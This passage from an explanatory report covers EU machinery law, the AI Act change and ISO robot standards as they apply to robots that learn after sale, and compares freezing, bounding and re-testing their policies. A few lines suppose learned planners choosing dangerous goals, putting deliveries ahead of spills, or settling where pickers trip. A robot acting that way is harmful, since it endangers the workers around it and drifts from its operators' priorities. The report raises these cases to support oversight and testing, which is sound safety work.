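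The records also have a narrow purpose, which is to let a national authority ask for proof that the machine conforms. They cover decisions by safety software, so they might not include a planner's reasons for rearranging the shelves. Another clause is more useful to the staff of aisle 12, because it requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to tell its operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why. The regulation's ergonomic principles also include avoiding a machine-determined work rate, which bears on injuries caused by the pace of robotic warehouses.

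The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machines that need an independent assessment before sale. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, which is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A robot that learned to detect people and brake for them would fall into these categories. A learned planner would not bring a robot with a conventional scanner into them, even if the planner sometimes chose dangerous goals.

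Not every later change requires a new assessment. The regulation defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain further protective measures. A robot's learning is therefore not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it from the start, so the original risk assessment has to anticipate what the robot might learn.

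The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Machines already placed on the market under the old directive may stay on sale.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

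The change keeps the existing requirements on self-evolving behaviour and the starting date, which a later official note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives as 20 January 2027. But the new requirements may do little about goal selection. Under the July regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation excludes systems meant solely to optimise performance, so a planner that decides how to make an aisle productive would probably not count as a safety component on its own.

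Manufacturers had asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposed postponing the five-year software log and the rules against tampering because the technical standards were not due until late 2026. Several industry associations also asked to delay the independent assessment of self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after official guidance was ready. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays, and the July regulation grants neither.

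### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show that they meet legal requirements. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation in a workplace. It clarifies the requirements for safety functions, adds cybersecurity requirements, and sorts robots into two classes, with a test of maximum force for the first.

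The standard also includes most of an earlier document on people and robots working together. Its first part avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is safe beside a person when it holds a sponge may be unsafe when it holds a knife. This makes the standard hard to apply to a robot that chooses its own goals, since each new goal could create an application that nobody has validated. No heading in the first part refers to machine learning.

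The standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone is a working adult, so it would not help protect a child in a kitchen. According to the British standards body BSI, it also leaves out the risks of robots moving around. A separate standard for driverless industrial trucks covers movement but excludes robots that have to balance. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, likewise found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stand stably without active control.

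ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It will cover industrial robots on legs, wheels or other supports that could become unstable without power. By June 2026, ISO had circulated a committee draft for comment. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in 2028.

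The draft covers only robots in industrial workplaces, and a second part will cover installing them. Until the standard is published, makers can sell humanoids if they meet the legal requirements, but they have to work out for themselves how to show the safety of a robot that may fall over when it stops.

### Freezing, bounding and re-approving

The simplest way to manage learning after sale is to freeze the robot's policy, so that the test results remain relevant as long as conditions stay similar. But the robot then can't adapt. If its gripper pads wear down and it starts dropping one tote in ten, it will keep dropping them until someone replaces the pads or the maker issues an update. A frozen planner can still choose new tasks, so the maker may also need to limit the robot to a fixed list of tasks.

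A less restrictive approach is to let the robot learn within limits. Fang and colleagues' practising arm did roughly this, using a frozen policy and a smaller network that learned limited corrections. If the corrections can shift the gripper by at most 2 centimetres from its tested path, engineers can check a 2-centimetre margin around that path once and then let the robot learn. The limit has to apply to the total shift, because if it applied to each step separately, fifty corrections in the same direction could move the gripper a metre from its tested path.

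Limits on speed, force and location work in the same way, and a monitor can enforce them whatever the robot learns. This approach fits the EU's requirement of a defined task and movement space better than unrestricted learning does. Its main drawback is that the limits also rule out some useful behaviour. It also doesn't prevent hazards that nobody thought to limit. For example, a robot might learn that the quickest place to sort envelopes is a spot within its permitted area where pickers trip over it.

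The maker can instead allow larger changes but test each new version before robots use it. This can catch some faults that no limit on changes would, such as a planner that has begun to put deliveries ahead of spills. But repeating the 10,000-hour test with 20 robots running day and night would take about three weeks, and a maker that wanted a new version every day would need more than 400 test robots. Simulation is much faster, but it finds only problems that the simulator reproduces.

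Delaying a repair can also endanger people. If a known fault injures one person a month, three months of testing could mean three more injuries. A maker might therefore approve narrow repairs quickly and require full tests for changes to how the robot selects goals. Even a narrow change can have wide effects, as Waymo found when a new prediction method caused its cars to drive past school buses. It would therefore make sense to try each update on a few robots first.

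A warehouse could also combine the three. At night, the robot would practise in a closed aisle under fixed limits on speed, force and location, and the learning algorithm would update only a copy of its policy. In the morning, the robot would return to work with the version the maker had approved. It would use the better grip on envelopes during the day shift only after the updated copy had passed the maker's tests.
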